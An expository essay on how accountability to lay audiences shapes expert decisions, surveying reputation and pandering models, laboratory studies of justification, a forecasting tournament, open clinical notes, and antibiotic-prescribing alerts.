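Floods are irregular, though, and the council may have to decide whether to rehire her before one comes. If it learns the result only some of the time, restoring the marsh still gives her 0.425 on average, while building the wall gives her 0.55 when there is no flood and 0.375 when there is. She does better by being honest only if the council learns the result at least 71 per cent of the time. In theory, then, outcome accountability works best for decisions with quick, clear results. Psychologists have also studied it in the laboratory.

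### Voters and officials

Voters can only keep an official or replace her, so she may lose the job over a small difference in reputation. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001) modelled an executive who wants re-election and knows more about a policy than voters do. In their model, whether she panders depends partly on how strong her challenger is, and the flood example can illustrate why.

Suppose a mayor faces the engineer's decision, with the same probabilities, and voters think her challenger is 50 per cent likely to be good. If she builds the wall, her reputation is 0.55, and she wins unless voters learn that she was wrong. If she restores the marsh, her reputation is 0.425, and she wins only if they learn that she was right. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article on Shotts's work (2011) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof". When her measurements favour the marsh, restoring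 it gives her a better chance of winning only if the chance that voters learn the result before the election is at least 89 per cent.

Against a challenger at 0.4, she wins with either choice unless voters learn that it was wrong, so she should follow her measurements. Against a challenger at 0.58, she wins only if voters learn that she was right, so she should again follow them. With these numbers, she has a reason to pander only when the contest is close. Canes-Wrone and colleagues also found that an executive sometimes has an electoral incentive to choose a policy that is both unpopular and bad for voters. In *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024), politicians who care only about winning may "anti-pander", so seeking votes does not always move policy towards what voters already believe.

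In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) consider voters who doubt an official's motives but not her competence. The official knows which action is best for the public but may not want it. If she cares more about re-election than about getting her way now, and voters will not learn the result before the election, she takes the popular action regardless of what she knows.

Suppose the popular action is right 60 per cent of the time and 70 per cent of officials want what is best for the public. With one decision before an election and one after it, elected officials get an average of 1.3 right. The first official panders by choosing the popular action (0.6), and whoever holds office after the election follows their own preference (0.7). An appointed official who never faces voters averages 1.4, and two referendums average 1.2. But if voters are likely enough to learn the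 result of the first decision before the election, even an official with other aims makes the right choice to keep her job. Elected officials then average 1.7, the best of the three arrangements.

Maskin and Tirole also let officials choose whether to spend resources finding out which action is right. If the popular action is right 70 per cent of the time, research changes an appointed official's decision in the other 30 per cent of cases. She would therefore spend up to 30 per cent of what she gains from a right decision. An elected official with the same aims who values re-election half as much as making the right decision would spend at most 15 per cent, because she loses her job if she acts on an unpopular finding. She would rather commission an opinion poll, which leaves her with no private knowledge to ignore. Maskin and Tirole conclude that highly technical decisions may be best left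 to officials who do not face re-election.

### Why seeing the result may not be enough

The engineer's honesty depends on the council treating every correct choice alike. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) analyzes the case where one choice is better evidence of ability than the other. The observer in the paper is a principal (the expert's employer), who may or may not be a layperson.

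Prat's numerical example fits a fund manager who must buy either a technology share or a utility share, each equally likely to do better. Half of managers are good. A good manager always recognises when the technology share will do better, but when the utility share will do better, her signal is right only half the time. A weak manager's signal is right half the time in both cases.

If managers follow their signals and an investor sees both the purchase and the result, the investor forms these beliefs:

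| Share bought | Technology did better | Utility did better |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2/3 likely to be good | 1/2 |
| Utility | 0 | 1/2 |

A manager who buys the utility share risks revealing that she is weak, because no good manager would have missed a winning technology share. If she wrongly buys the technology share, her reputation stays at 1/2, since good managers make that mistake as often as weak ones. So she buys the technology share whatever her signal is, and she is right half the time.

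If the investor sees only whether the manager picked the better share, and not which share she bought, the manager can improve her reputation only by being right. She therefore follows her signal and is right five times in eight. If the investor also sees which share she bought, her decisions get worse, and her ability is harder to judge because good and weak managers buy the same share.

This problem disappears if good experts' advantage over weak ones is similar enough for both choices. In Prat's example, managers act honestly again if good managers also recognise at least three-quarters of the cases in which the utility share will do better. The problem doesn't arise in the flood example because good engineers have the same advantage over weak ones in both kinds of town.

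Once the manager has acted on her signal, the investor always learns more by looking at what she bought. Prat finds that the investor tends to be most tempted to look when the manager's expectation of being watched does the most harm, so the investor has to commit in advance to not looking. Prat also finds that an employer who is more likely to learn the results can safely watch the decisions more closely. Sweden's freedom of information law fits this pattern, since citizens have no right to information about a public decision until officials implement it. Economists have tested related predictions on the US Federal Reserve.

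Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, give a different reason why experts might conform even when results are visible. In their model, managers want to impress the labour market, which is not a lay audience, and may ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, identifies the key assumption that good managers all see part of the same truth, while weak managers see unrelated noise. Good managers therefore tend to agree, even when they are wrong. If two managers buy a share that collapses, they might both be good managers misled by the same evidence. A manager who bought it alone looks more like a weak one, so the second manager to decide can protect her reputation by copying the first.

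Fox and Van Weelden point out in *Costly transparency* that even honest attempts to be right can be harmful if some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a baby has a 10 per cent chance of a serious infection, and missing it would be fifty times as bad as a needless night in hospital. A doctor whose reputation depends on how often she is right would send the baby home, because it is probably well. But the expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5 if she sends it home and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if she admits it. An audience that counted her mistakes without considering how serious they were would encourage the worse decision.

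### An honest expert whom nobody hires

A lay audience may also worry that the expert is cheating it. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) show how the wish to look honest can destroy the whole benefit of hiring an expert. Their main example is a car mechanic whose customers cannot tell what their cars need.

Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, but a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers know which repairs the mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them. A wrong repair costs a customer more than a right one is worth, so customers stay away after too many engine replacements.

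Suppose 100 engine replacements in a row would drive customers away. After 99, an honest mechanic who cares enough about future business will do a tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine, because this proves he is not the bad type. The next customer foresees this and stays away. That means 99 replacements are enough to end his business, so he has the same incentive after 98, and so on back to the start. In the limit, as mechanics become more patient, customers hardly ever hire even an honest one.

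Letting later customers see whether the repaired cars work does not necessarily help. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, find that the result still holds if the mechanic's diagnosis is sometimes wrong, however rarely. An engine replacement can then still suggest a bad mechanic, whether or not the car works afterwards.

People do hire mechanics and doctors. Ely and colleagues suggest that some customers may come without working this out, which lets the expert build a record. A less patient expert may also behave honestly for a long time. The argument fails if enough mechanics are sure to do the right repair regardless of their reputation. Ely and Välimäki also find that the losses can be avoided when customers, too, have a long-term interest in the relationship.

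### What the models leave out

The engineer who builds the wall still thinks the marsh is more likely to be right, but she chose the wall for the sake of her reputation. If the council asked, she could say that walls are right in 70 per cent of towns, which is true and easy for the public to understand, but isn't why she chose one. The models explain this kind of conformity well. They explain little about how she might come to believe her own public reason, because they fix in advance how much she trusts her measurements. A real engineer who had built walls for ten years might stop trusting her measurements, or stop taking them carefully.

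The engineer also doesn't know how good she is. If she did, a good engineer whose measurements favoured the marsh would be 79 per cent sure of it, and a weak one only 39 per cent. Choosing the marsh could then signal confidence. Prat finds that this self-knowledge weakens the incentive to conform, but the main results still hold.

In these models, the councillors know how often a wall is the right choice and apply Bayes' rule correctly. Real lay audiences may be wrong about what good experts usually do, just as non-climbers are wrong about which climbs are hard. An engineer who wants to impress such an audience has to do what it mistakenly expects of a good expert. The engineer in the models also cannot explain herself or have a colleague vouch for her measurements, because the councillors see only what she builds.

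## What do experiments on justification show?

The reputation models leave out explanations, but psychologists have studied what happens when people have to give reasons. Typically they tell some participants that they will have to justify their judgements, tell others that they won't, and compare what the two groups think and choose. Most participants have been students, and usually the audience has been other students or there has been no audience at all, so the results apply only indirectly to experts who answer to laypeople.

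### Audiences with known and unknown views

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition fees and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The researchers promised some participants complete anonymity. The others expected to defend their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of this second group knew nothing about their partner, while the rest had heard that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

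About half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before giving an opinion. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is most liberal, those with no audience averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal partner 5.49, and those expecting a conservative partner 4.37. People who know what their audience thinks can avoid the work of weighing arguments by taking a position it will obviously accept, a strategy Tetlock calls the *acceptability heuristic*.

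Participants who knew nothing about their partner had no such position to take, and they thought harder. Raters scored the written thoughts for complexity. Someone who simply condemned the death penalty as barbaric scored 1, and someone torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. The average was 1.56 with no audience, 1.66 or 1.76 with a partner whose views were known, and 2.05 with a partner whose views were unknown. Tetlock calls this *pre-emptive self-criticism*, meaning that people look for objections before a critic can raise them. The effect was modest, since 2.05 is only about halfway between seeing one side of a question and seeing two.

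Accountability had the opposite effect on the remaining participants, who gave their opinions before writing down their thoughts. Those with no audience scored 1.64 for complexity, while those who expected a conversation scored between 1.32 and 1.47 because they spent their effort on reasons why they were right. They had known about the conversation all along, so they became defensive because they had committed themselves to an opinion, not because they learned about the conversation afterwards.

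Only the participants who had written down their thoughts first moved towards a known audience's views, although Tetlock and his colleagues had expected people to do so more or less automatically. The thoughts had shifted too, even though the experimenters had promised to keep them confidential. People expecting a liberal partner listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 1.49 and 0.93 for those expecting a conservative. Tetlock and his colleagues concluded that participants had tried to see the issue as their partner would and had adopted some of that view. When they adjusted statistically for the thoughts, the shift in opinion shrank but did not disappear. So the audience probably changed some of the reasons people had, as well as what they were willing to say.

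*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, worsens it or has no effect. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) reports that judgement typically improved under two of the conditions that Tetlock described to Beck: early warning and an audience whose views are unknown. Some of the evidence comes from Tetlock's earlier experiments, in which people who expected to justify themselves were less overconfident and relied less on first impressions. But few real arrangements meet the conditions. Tetlock said in an interview carried by Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that the effective ones need careful design.

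Tetlock's further condition, that people respect their audience, may be especially hard to meet with a lay audience. A surgeon can fear a jury's verdict without thinking the jury is qualified to judge surgery. She then has a reason to prepare a defence, but less reason to ask whether the jury might be right.

### Choosing what is easy to defend

Opinions on the death penalty have no right answer, and participants can change them without consequence. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied product choices, which could show whether people who expected to justify themselves picked different products.

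Simonson gave 372 marketing students at three American universities a series of shopping decisions. Half of them answered in confidence. The other half put their names on their answers and learned that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to explain. In one decision, a six-pack of beer cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, while another cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. Some students also saw a third beer that was plainly worse than one of these two. For example, a $3.10 beer with a rating of 75 is as good as the $2.80 beer but costs more. The percentages choosing the $2.80 beer were:

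| | Only the two beers | With a $3.10 beer, also rated 75 | With a $2.20 beer, also rated 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in confidence | 64% | 67% | 57% |
| Expecting to justify the choice | 73% | 87% | 53% |

Adding a third beer that hardly anyone should want changed how many students chose the $2.80 beer. Its share rose when the third beer made it look good and fell when the third beer made its rival look good. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*, and it contradicts most theories of choice, which imply that adding an option can never make an existing one more popular. Changing the third beer moved the $2.80 beer's share by 10 percentage points among students who answered in confidence and by 34 points among those who expected to explain their choice. Averaged over this decision and a similar one about cars, the shift was about 17 points larger among students who expected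 to explain.

The extra $3.10 beer is useful to a student who has to explain her choice. The $2.80 beer offers ten more points of quality than the $1.90 beer for another 90 cents, so it is better value only for people who think a point is worth more than 9 cents. The student does not know whether her classmates think so. But nobody in the class can dispute that the $2.80 beer is better than the $3.10 beer, because that is true whatever a point is worth. This gives her a reason for buying the $2.80 beer that everyone can understand, although it has no bearing on whether she should have bought the $1.90 one.

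Students also guessed at what the class would admire. When the extra beer favoured the $1.90 brand, 44 per cent of those who expected to explain their choice chose that brand, hardly more than the 42 per cent of those whose choices were confidential. Simonson's explanation is that they expected the class to think better of good beer than of cheap beer.

In the *compromise effect*, an option becomes more popular because it is in the middle. In one experiment, students chose between two calculator batteries. One lasted 12 hours and had a 2 per cent chance of corroding, and the other lasted 14 hours and had a 4 per cent chance. The catalogue also listed a third battery, which was out of stock. When the third battery lasted 10 hours and never corroded, the 12-hour battery was in the middle, and 66 per cent of students chose it. When the third battery lasted 16 hours and had a 6 per cent chance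 of corroding, the 14-hour battery was in the middle, and only 40 per cent chose the 12-hour one.

It is less clear that having to justify a choice strengthens this effect. It did so in a pilot study with 147 students, but in the main study the average difference was only 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Simonson notes that the warning about having to explain seemed to work less well at two of the universities, and that the expected difference appeared at the third. The third university's result is weaker evidence than the original test because Simonson singled it out only after seeing the overall result.

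Another 100 students predicted how a class would react to each choice, and their answers suggest why the two effects might differ. They expected an option that clearly beat another to attract less criticism and be easier to justify. They also expected less criticism for a middle option, but did not think it would be easier to justify, and some described people who always choose the middle as "wishy washy". An expert who mainly wants to avoid blame might therefore choose differently from one who needs a good argument.

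Simonson also asked graduate students to think aloud as they chose. One had earlier rated the importance of a supermarket's distance as 10 out of 10 and that of its variety as 4. The student first chose the nearest shop, then noticed that a second shop was both closer and better stocked than a third, and switched to the second. The third shop had no bearing on whether the second was worth the longer journey, but the comparison between them seems to have become the reason the student acted on. No class was going to judge this choice, although an experimenter was recording it. The attraction effect also appeared among students whose answers were confidential, so people seem to want defensible reasons for themselves too.

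Simonson expected such reasons to matter most when people are unsure what they want, so they may matter less to a paediatrician who is certain that a baby is ill than to a student with no strong feelings about beer. On the other hand, the pressure in the experiment was weak. The students who were warned rated their chance of having to explain at only 4.2 out of 10, compared with 2.2 for the others.

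### When giving reasons makes judgement worse

Putting a judgement into words may change it, even if nobody will read the words. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams, and half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it. The ratings of the students who wrote down reasons agreed less with those of expert tasters than did the ratings of students who only tasted the jams.

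A second experiment, with 243 students choosing college courses, had a similar result. Students who analysed their reasons chose courses that experts rated less highly, and so did students who worked through every feature of every course. Wilson and Schooler think that looking for reasons drew students' attention to features that did not matter much, while going through every feature made all the courses look alike.

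These students were not trying to please anyone. In a version of the jam experiment that Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel prepared for teaching, the experimenter discards the written reasons and keeps the ratings anonymous. If putting reasons into words causes the harm, a sympathetic audience would not prevent it.

A student who disagrees with experts about jam is not obviously wrong, since the student may like it sweeter than they do. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that people who change their minds after thinking about their reasons might be better informed. When they argue that the change can do harm, they assume that people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked to think about reasons.

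Sieck, Quinn and Schooler's *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (1999) used a task with a clearer standard. Students read pairs of stories and rated how well they matched. In one story, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A good analogy keeps the plot but changes the characters. For example, a country attacks its neighbour, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace. A superficial match also has a bird, a hunter and a gift of feathers, but this hunter breaks his promise and shoots the bird with an arrow that carries her feathers.

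In the larger of two experiments, with 128 participants, those who wrote down reasons before rating were worse at telling good analogies from superficial matches. On a five-point scale, they gave the good analogies 3.9 and the superficial matches 3.5. Participants who gave no reasons also rated the good analogies at about 3.9, but they gave the superficial matches only about 2.9. The smaller experiment, with 72 students, found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

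In their written reasons, participants compared single events, such as one character attacking another, five times as often as they compared whole plots, and 81 per cent of their comparisons of plots were vague. Sieck and colleagues argue that whatever people manage to put into words becomes more prominent in their minds and so counts for more. Participants who just wrote out the first story from memory did not become worse at telling good analogies from superficial ones, so writing alone did not cause the decline. But if Sieck and colleagues are right, students who wrote more about plots should have been better at recognising a good analogy, and in the smaller experiment they were hardly any better.

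On this account, giving reasons should help when the important features are easy to describe and do harm when they are not. Sieck and colleagues cite earlier studies that fit this prediction. People solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, better when they had to give a reason for each move, but people who had described a face were worse at recognising it later. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found in one study that explicit reasoning worsened judgement on an "intuitive" task and improved it on an "analytic" one.

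If the same holds for doctors, it could explain how a paediatrician who keeps recording babies' breathing comes to base her decisions on it, even if no parent or court ever reads her notes. This would be one way to develop what Nguyen calls internalised guidance, which does not need an audience.

### Does explaining drive out judgement that cannot be explained?

The harm does not always appear. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, found no significant difference when people gave reasons before rating their options. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, directly tested whether having to explain their judgements makes people rely less on experience and more on rules.

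Hoffmann and colleagues taught people to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. People can do this by rule, giving each feature a weight and adding up the results, or by memory, comparing a new bug with similar ones they have seen. In the first experiment, with 144 participants in Berlin, the features combined in a complicated way, so memory worked better. In the second, with 110 in Basel, a bug's toxicity was a simple weighted sum of its features, which suits a rule. The researchers expected that people who had to explain themselves would rely more on rules, and so do worse in the first experiment and better in the second.

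Each participant judged 250 bugs and learned the right answer after each one. On 20 randomly chosen occasions, participants in the justification group had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it, and could win a €50 voucher if that person succeeded. The audience therefore knew only what the written explanation revealed about the bugs, which makes it more like a lay audience than most.

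Neither prediction came true. When participants in Berlin judged new bugs on a 50-point scale, the typical error was 6.2 points in the justification group and 5.5 in the group that never had to explain. The results were more than five times as likely if the groups did not really differ as if they did. About half of each group judged by rule (49 and 44 per cent). In Basel, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8, and people who had to explain were no more likely to use a rule. Only confidence changed, dipping slightly just after people had written an explanation.

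Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that 20 explanations may have been too few to change anyone's approach, and that an interview would have put people under more pressure than a written note. All the participants earned money for accuracy on every bug, so even those who never had to explain were accountable for outcomes. Someone who learned the right answer 250 times had good reason to stick with whatever worked. A paediatrician seldom has that reason, because she may never find out what happened to the babies she sent home.

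Hoffmann and colleagues also mention an experiment by DeCaro and others in which people learned to sort objects less well when they were filmed, but only when no simple rule worked. The filmed participants seem to have given up an intuitive approach and looked for rules, as Hoffmann and colleagues had expected their own participants to do. Being watched continuously may have a stronger effect than having to explain one judgement in twelve.

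In the bug experiments, participants who gave fuller explanations were not noticeably more accurate. The correlation between how much information people put into their explanations and how well they had learned the task was close to zero in Berlin and only 0.16 in Basel, so readers would have gained almost nothing by trusting those who explained most fully.

### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

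In earlier laboratory studies, people who had to justify how they reached their decisions generally judged better than those who had to answer for the outcomes. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that outcome accountability worsened judgment rather than that process accountability improved it. But most of those studies lasted a single session, which gave people little chance to learn from their results.

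Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer comparison during a ten-month tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 volunteers, most of them well educated, estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. All of them first took the same 90-minute forecasting course. The researchers then told some that only their accuracy would count, others that only their process would count, and the rest that both would count equally.

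Half of the process score depended on signs of diligence that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated their forecasts. The other half came from fellow forecasters' ratings of how useful each explanation was and how well it applied the training. Each explanation had about eleven raters on average, who did not know who had written it. The raters had the same training as the forecasters, so the experiment tested review by peers.

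The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If someone gives an event a 75 per cent chance and it occurs, the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The averaged forecasts of people accountable for outcomes scored 0.277, compared with 0.297 for those accountable for both and 0.330 for those accountable for process. On a question with two possible answers, someone who always gave the correct one a 63 per cent chance would score about 0.277, and someone who always gave it 59 per cent would score about 0.330. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.411, but Chang and colleagues did not assign people to it at random, and its members had no training.

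Process accountability helped the people who read the explanations. These raters were forecasting the same events and could revise their estimates after reading an explanation. Their accuracy improved more when the writer was accountable for process. Chang and colleagues had reasoned that people who must defend their thinking try harder to turn tacit knowledge into something others can use, which leaves them less attention for experimenting with new approaches. If so, an organisation that makes its experts explain themselves may get somewhat less accurate judgements from them but more useful advice for everyone else.

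The tournament suited outcome accountability well because forecasters learned the answers to about three of their questions a month. The council in the flood example also soon learned whether the wall was right. Chang and colleagues also warn that different guidelines, or quicker feedback on process, might have changed the result.

### What carries over to experts?

Reviews of workplace accountability also describe mixed results. Hall and colleagues found 57 empirical studies in organisational settings published since 1998, and concluded that accountability can do good or harm depending on the circumstances. Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and Schillemans reviewed the experiments in *Lessons for Public Administration from Five Decades of Experimental and Behavioral Research* because governments have invested heavily in accountability systems whose reported effects are mixed.

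Some laboratory findings probably understate how accountability affects experts. A doctor who has to defend a decision may risk her career, while a student defending her choice of beer to the class risks only brief embarrassment. Experts have also usually committed themselves to earlier decisions, and commitment made Tetlock's participants defensive. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which people put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

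Other findings, such as those of the jam experiment, may overstate how much justification distorts experts' judgements. Students who have never thought about jam lack the vocabulary to describe it, so they fall back on whatever they can name. A professional taster has that vocabulary, so putting her judgement into words may distort it less. How much this protects an expert would depend on how much of her knowledge is tacit. The jam experiment didn't test this, because it used experts only to provide the standard for comparison.

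The audiences also differ. Tetlock's participants expected to meet someone who could judge an argument about the death penalty as well as they could. An expert facing laypeople may know that they won't follow her best argument, whatever their opinions. To criticise her own thinking in advance, she would then have to anticipate objections from people who cannot see its real weaknesses. She might prepare carefully for questions about a baby's breathing but never ask herself whether she has misread how the baby looks.

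One experiment, reported in *Do the Right Thing* (*Marketing Science*, 1999), did use professionals. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about 12 advertisements. They recorded their private opinion of each one, then received research data about it and predicted how much consumers would like it. Some of them expected to have to justify their predictions. The recorded opinions made it possible to estimate how much weight each person gave to their own judgement and how much to the research.

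Researchers and account managers relied more on the data when they expected to justify themselves, whereas the creative staff relied on it less. According to the study, people favour the style of decision that their own constituency respects, which meant figures for the researchers and account managers, and empathy and personal judgement for the creative staff. Accountable staff examined the data more carefully and gave more weight to their own opinion when the research was a poor guide. But accountability also made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not they were accurate.

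This is better evidence of a change in the reasons experts act on than a record of decisions alone would be, because it shows professionals weighing the same two grounds differently when they expect to explain themselves. It also suggests that accountability need not push experts away from trained judgement, as long as the people they answer to respect it. The creative staff answered to others who valued a feel for what works. If they had to satisfy a client who trusted only figures, the same tendency would presumably lead them to rely more on the research, even where their own judgement was better.

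## Do doctors decide differently when others read their reasons?

The advertising staff who relied more on trained judgement answered to colleagues who respected it. Doctors' notes used to have similar readers, mainly other clinicians and the doctors themselves. Many health systems now let patients read these notes online, a practice called *open notes*. This comes closest to a natural test of accountability to laypeople. The doctor treats the same kinds of patients as before, but a reader without medical training may now object to her notes or ask her to explain them.

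### Patients as readers

*For Whom the Note Scrolls* traces the idea of giving patients free access to their records to a 1973 article by Budd Shenkin and David Warner, who argued that it would educate patients and improve the records. In 2010, three American health systems tried it with about 20,000 patients. The primary care doctors volunteered and could exclude some of their patients. Other American hospitals followed, as did health services in Sweden, Norway and Estonia.

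A rule under the 21st Century Cures Act made sharing compulsory in the United States from 5 April 2021. Health systems must now give patients digital access to their records "without delay" and free of charge (Leonard, Zackula and Wilcher, 2023, *Attitudes and Experiences of Clinicians After Mandated Implementation of Open Notes*). With few exceptions, the rule covers the notes doctors write after each visit.

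Most of the evidence on what changed comes from asking clinicians. In *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients*, DesRoches, Leveille and colleagues (2020) surveyed clinicians at the three original health systems, most of whom had been sharing notes for years. Among doctors, 58 per cent said that open notes had changed their use of language that might seem critical of the patient, and 41 per cent had changed their use of terms such as "noncompliant". For 23 per cent, the change affected the reasoning they wrote down as well as the tone, because they had changed how they recorded the *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Twenty-two per cent of doctors thought their notes had become less valuable to other clinicians, while three-quarters saw no difference. Only 27 per cent of the clinicians invited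 replied, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

These health systems had chosen to open their notes. Leonard and colleagues surveyed 614 clinicians in Kansas in the summer of 2021, a few months after the rule forced their health systems to open notes. Just over half said they had changed how they wrote. Some had stopped naming certain diagnoses they were considering, to avoid frightening patients. One could no longer mention a mother's risk of domestic violence in her child's notes, because her partner could read them.

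*Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation* (Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of what happened after patients gained online access to their records. The proportion of clinicians who said they had become less candid ranged from 15 to 52 per cent. In a small Swedish survey cited in *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* (Blease, Torous and Hägglund, 2020), 67 per cent of oncologists said so. Clinicians in the reviewed studies reported leaving out tentative diagnoses, worries and gut feelings. A few kept *shadow records*, private notes that patients could not see. In two of the reviewed studies, fewer clinicians had become less candid than had expected to.

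The kind of impression that makes a paediatrician admit a baby is one of the first things clinicians leave out of notes that patients can read. A clinician who leaves it out may still act on it, in which case only the stated reason has changed. O'Neill would have predicted this, and Meier-Diedrich and colleagues discuss both her argument and Nguyen's.

But other readers distorted the record before patients did. In *Psychiatrists' perceptions of conditions and consequences*, a German psychiatrist describes pressure from health insurers and senior doctors to make patients look sicker on paper than they were, so that insurers would not refuse to pay. The psychiatrist wondered how to explain such a note to a patient who had made great progress. In that clinic, letting patients read the notes might make doctors write them more honestly.

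### What happened to the notes themselves

Only 8 of the 42 studies in the review examined actual notes. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?* (Rahimian, Warner and colleagues, 2021), one of the largest, analysed 143,888 notes and letters by 60 cancer and blood specialists at a Boston hospital that opened its notes to patients in November 2013. The average progress note, which records how a patient is doing from visit to visit, grew by about five sentences, from 6,174 to 6,648 characters. Progress notes also became slightly easier to read, with their average American school grade level falling from 11.50 to 11.33. Letters to other doctors stayed the same length.

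These changes are smaller than one might expect from the surveys. There was also no comparison group, so anything else that altered the hospital's notes between 2012 and 2016 could have caused them. And the most important change that clinicians report would not show up in a character count. If a doctor deletes "possible lymphoma" and adds a paragraph explaining the patient's tablets, her note gets longer and easier to read, but it no longer mentions a diagnosis she was considering.

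Other studies of notes have found changes in different directions. According to the review, two found that notes became harder to read after patients gained access. In another oncology study, the phrase "concerning for" became less common and "improving" more common, which may be because doctors were hiding their worries or because more of their patients were getting better.

Human raters can notice changes in clinical notes that a computer misses. In *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025), trained raters scored 876 notes about 97 patients at three German psychiatric clinics. After the introduction of open notes, which patients can read, demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21 and comprehensible language rose from 2.47 to 2.73, on a scale from 1 (absent) to 3 (present). The notes also became less strictly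 factual and more likely to include the patient's point of view.

But the clinicians in this study wrote their usual notes in the clinic's internal system, then copied or rewrote them for a separate patient portal. The raters compared old internal notes with new portal notes, so the results show how clinicians write for patients when colleagues have another version to rely on. American doctors under the 2021 rule usually have to write one note for both patients and colleagues.

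All ten clinicians interviewed at the clinics said that the content of their notes had stayed the same, at least to some degree. Yet three deliberately omitted certain things, and one psychologist left out concerns that a patient might be heading for a crisis. A psychiatrist found that writing for patients helped to put the conversation in order. This resembles the pre-emptive self-criticism in Tetlock's experiments, except that the psychiatrist was organising thoughts after the session, when most decisions had already been made.

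### Did anyone receive different treatment?

None of these studies shows that doctors treated patients differently once patients could read the doctors' reasons. The review covered only changes in documentation, and the researchers who examined notes measured the language in them.

A change to the record might affect later treatment in two ways. Blease and colleagues describe notes as "cognitive scaffolding" that supports a doctor's memory and reasoning. A doctor who does not write down an unlikely but dangerous diagnosis may forget to rule it out at the next visit. The omission could also mislead a colleague. If the paediatrician records only fast breathing and poor feeding, a night doctor who sees the baby breathing normally might send it home, unaware that the first doctor was worried about something else. Accountability would then have changed a decision without changing the accountable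 doctor's reasons.

Researchers could look for such effects by comparing how often doctors ordered tests or admitted patients before and after their hospital opened its notes to patients. American hospitals did this at different times before 2021, so those that had not yet changed could serve as controls. If doctors ordered more tests after the change, it might be because they wanted something to show their new readers, or because patients who had read their notes were asking for tests.

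### Explaining a prescription to colleagues

Better evidence shows that writing down a reason can change treatment when the expected readers are other clinicians. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The trial concerned colds, bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics seldom help because viruses cause nearly all cases.

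*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an alert that some practices used when a doctor prescribed an antibiotic for one of these illnesses. The alert summarised the guideline and asked for a reason, which went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the doctor typed nothing, the words "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" would appear in the record instead. She could avoid either entry by cancelling the prescription.

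Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing in these practices fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent of visits. In control practices, where clinicians received only education about the guidelines, it fell from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent. The requirement to give a reason therefore accounts for about 7 of the 18 percentage points, and the rest of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

The 7-point change in what doctors did may not have come from imagining that someone would read their reasons. Persell and colleagues expected the alert to succeed because it reminded doctors of the professional standard, exposed them to their colleagues' judgement, and made prescribing more trouble than not prescribing. A busy doctor might have cancelled the antibiotic to avoid typing. To separate these effects, a trial would need a group that typed a reason nobody else could read.

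A smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), randomised 28 clinicians at a single Chicago clinic and found no effect. Prescribing for the same kinds of illness fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent overall, and the odds of an inappropriate prescription were almost the same with and without the alert (an odds ratio of 0.98). Even the four clinicians who received no intervention cut their rate from about 12 per cent to under 4 per cent. They knew that researchers were watching, and they worked alongside colleagues who were seeing the alerts. With so little inappropriate prescribing left, the pilot had little chance of detecting a benefit, and its margin of error included both a halving and a doubling of the odds.

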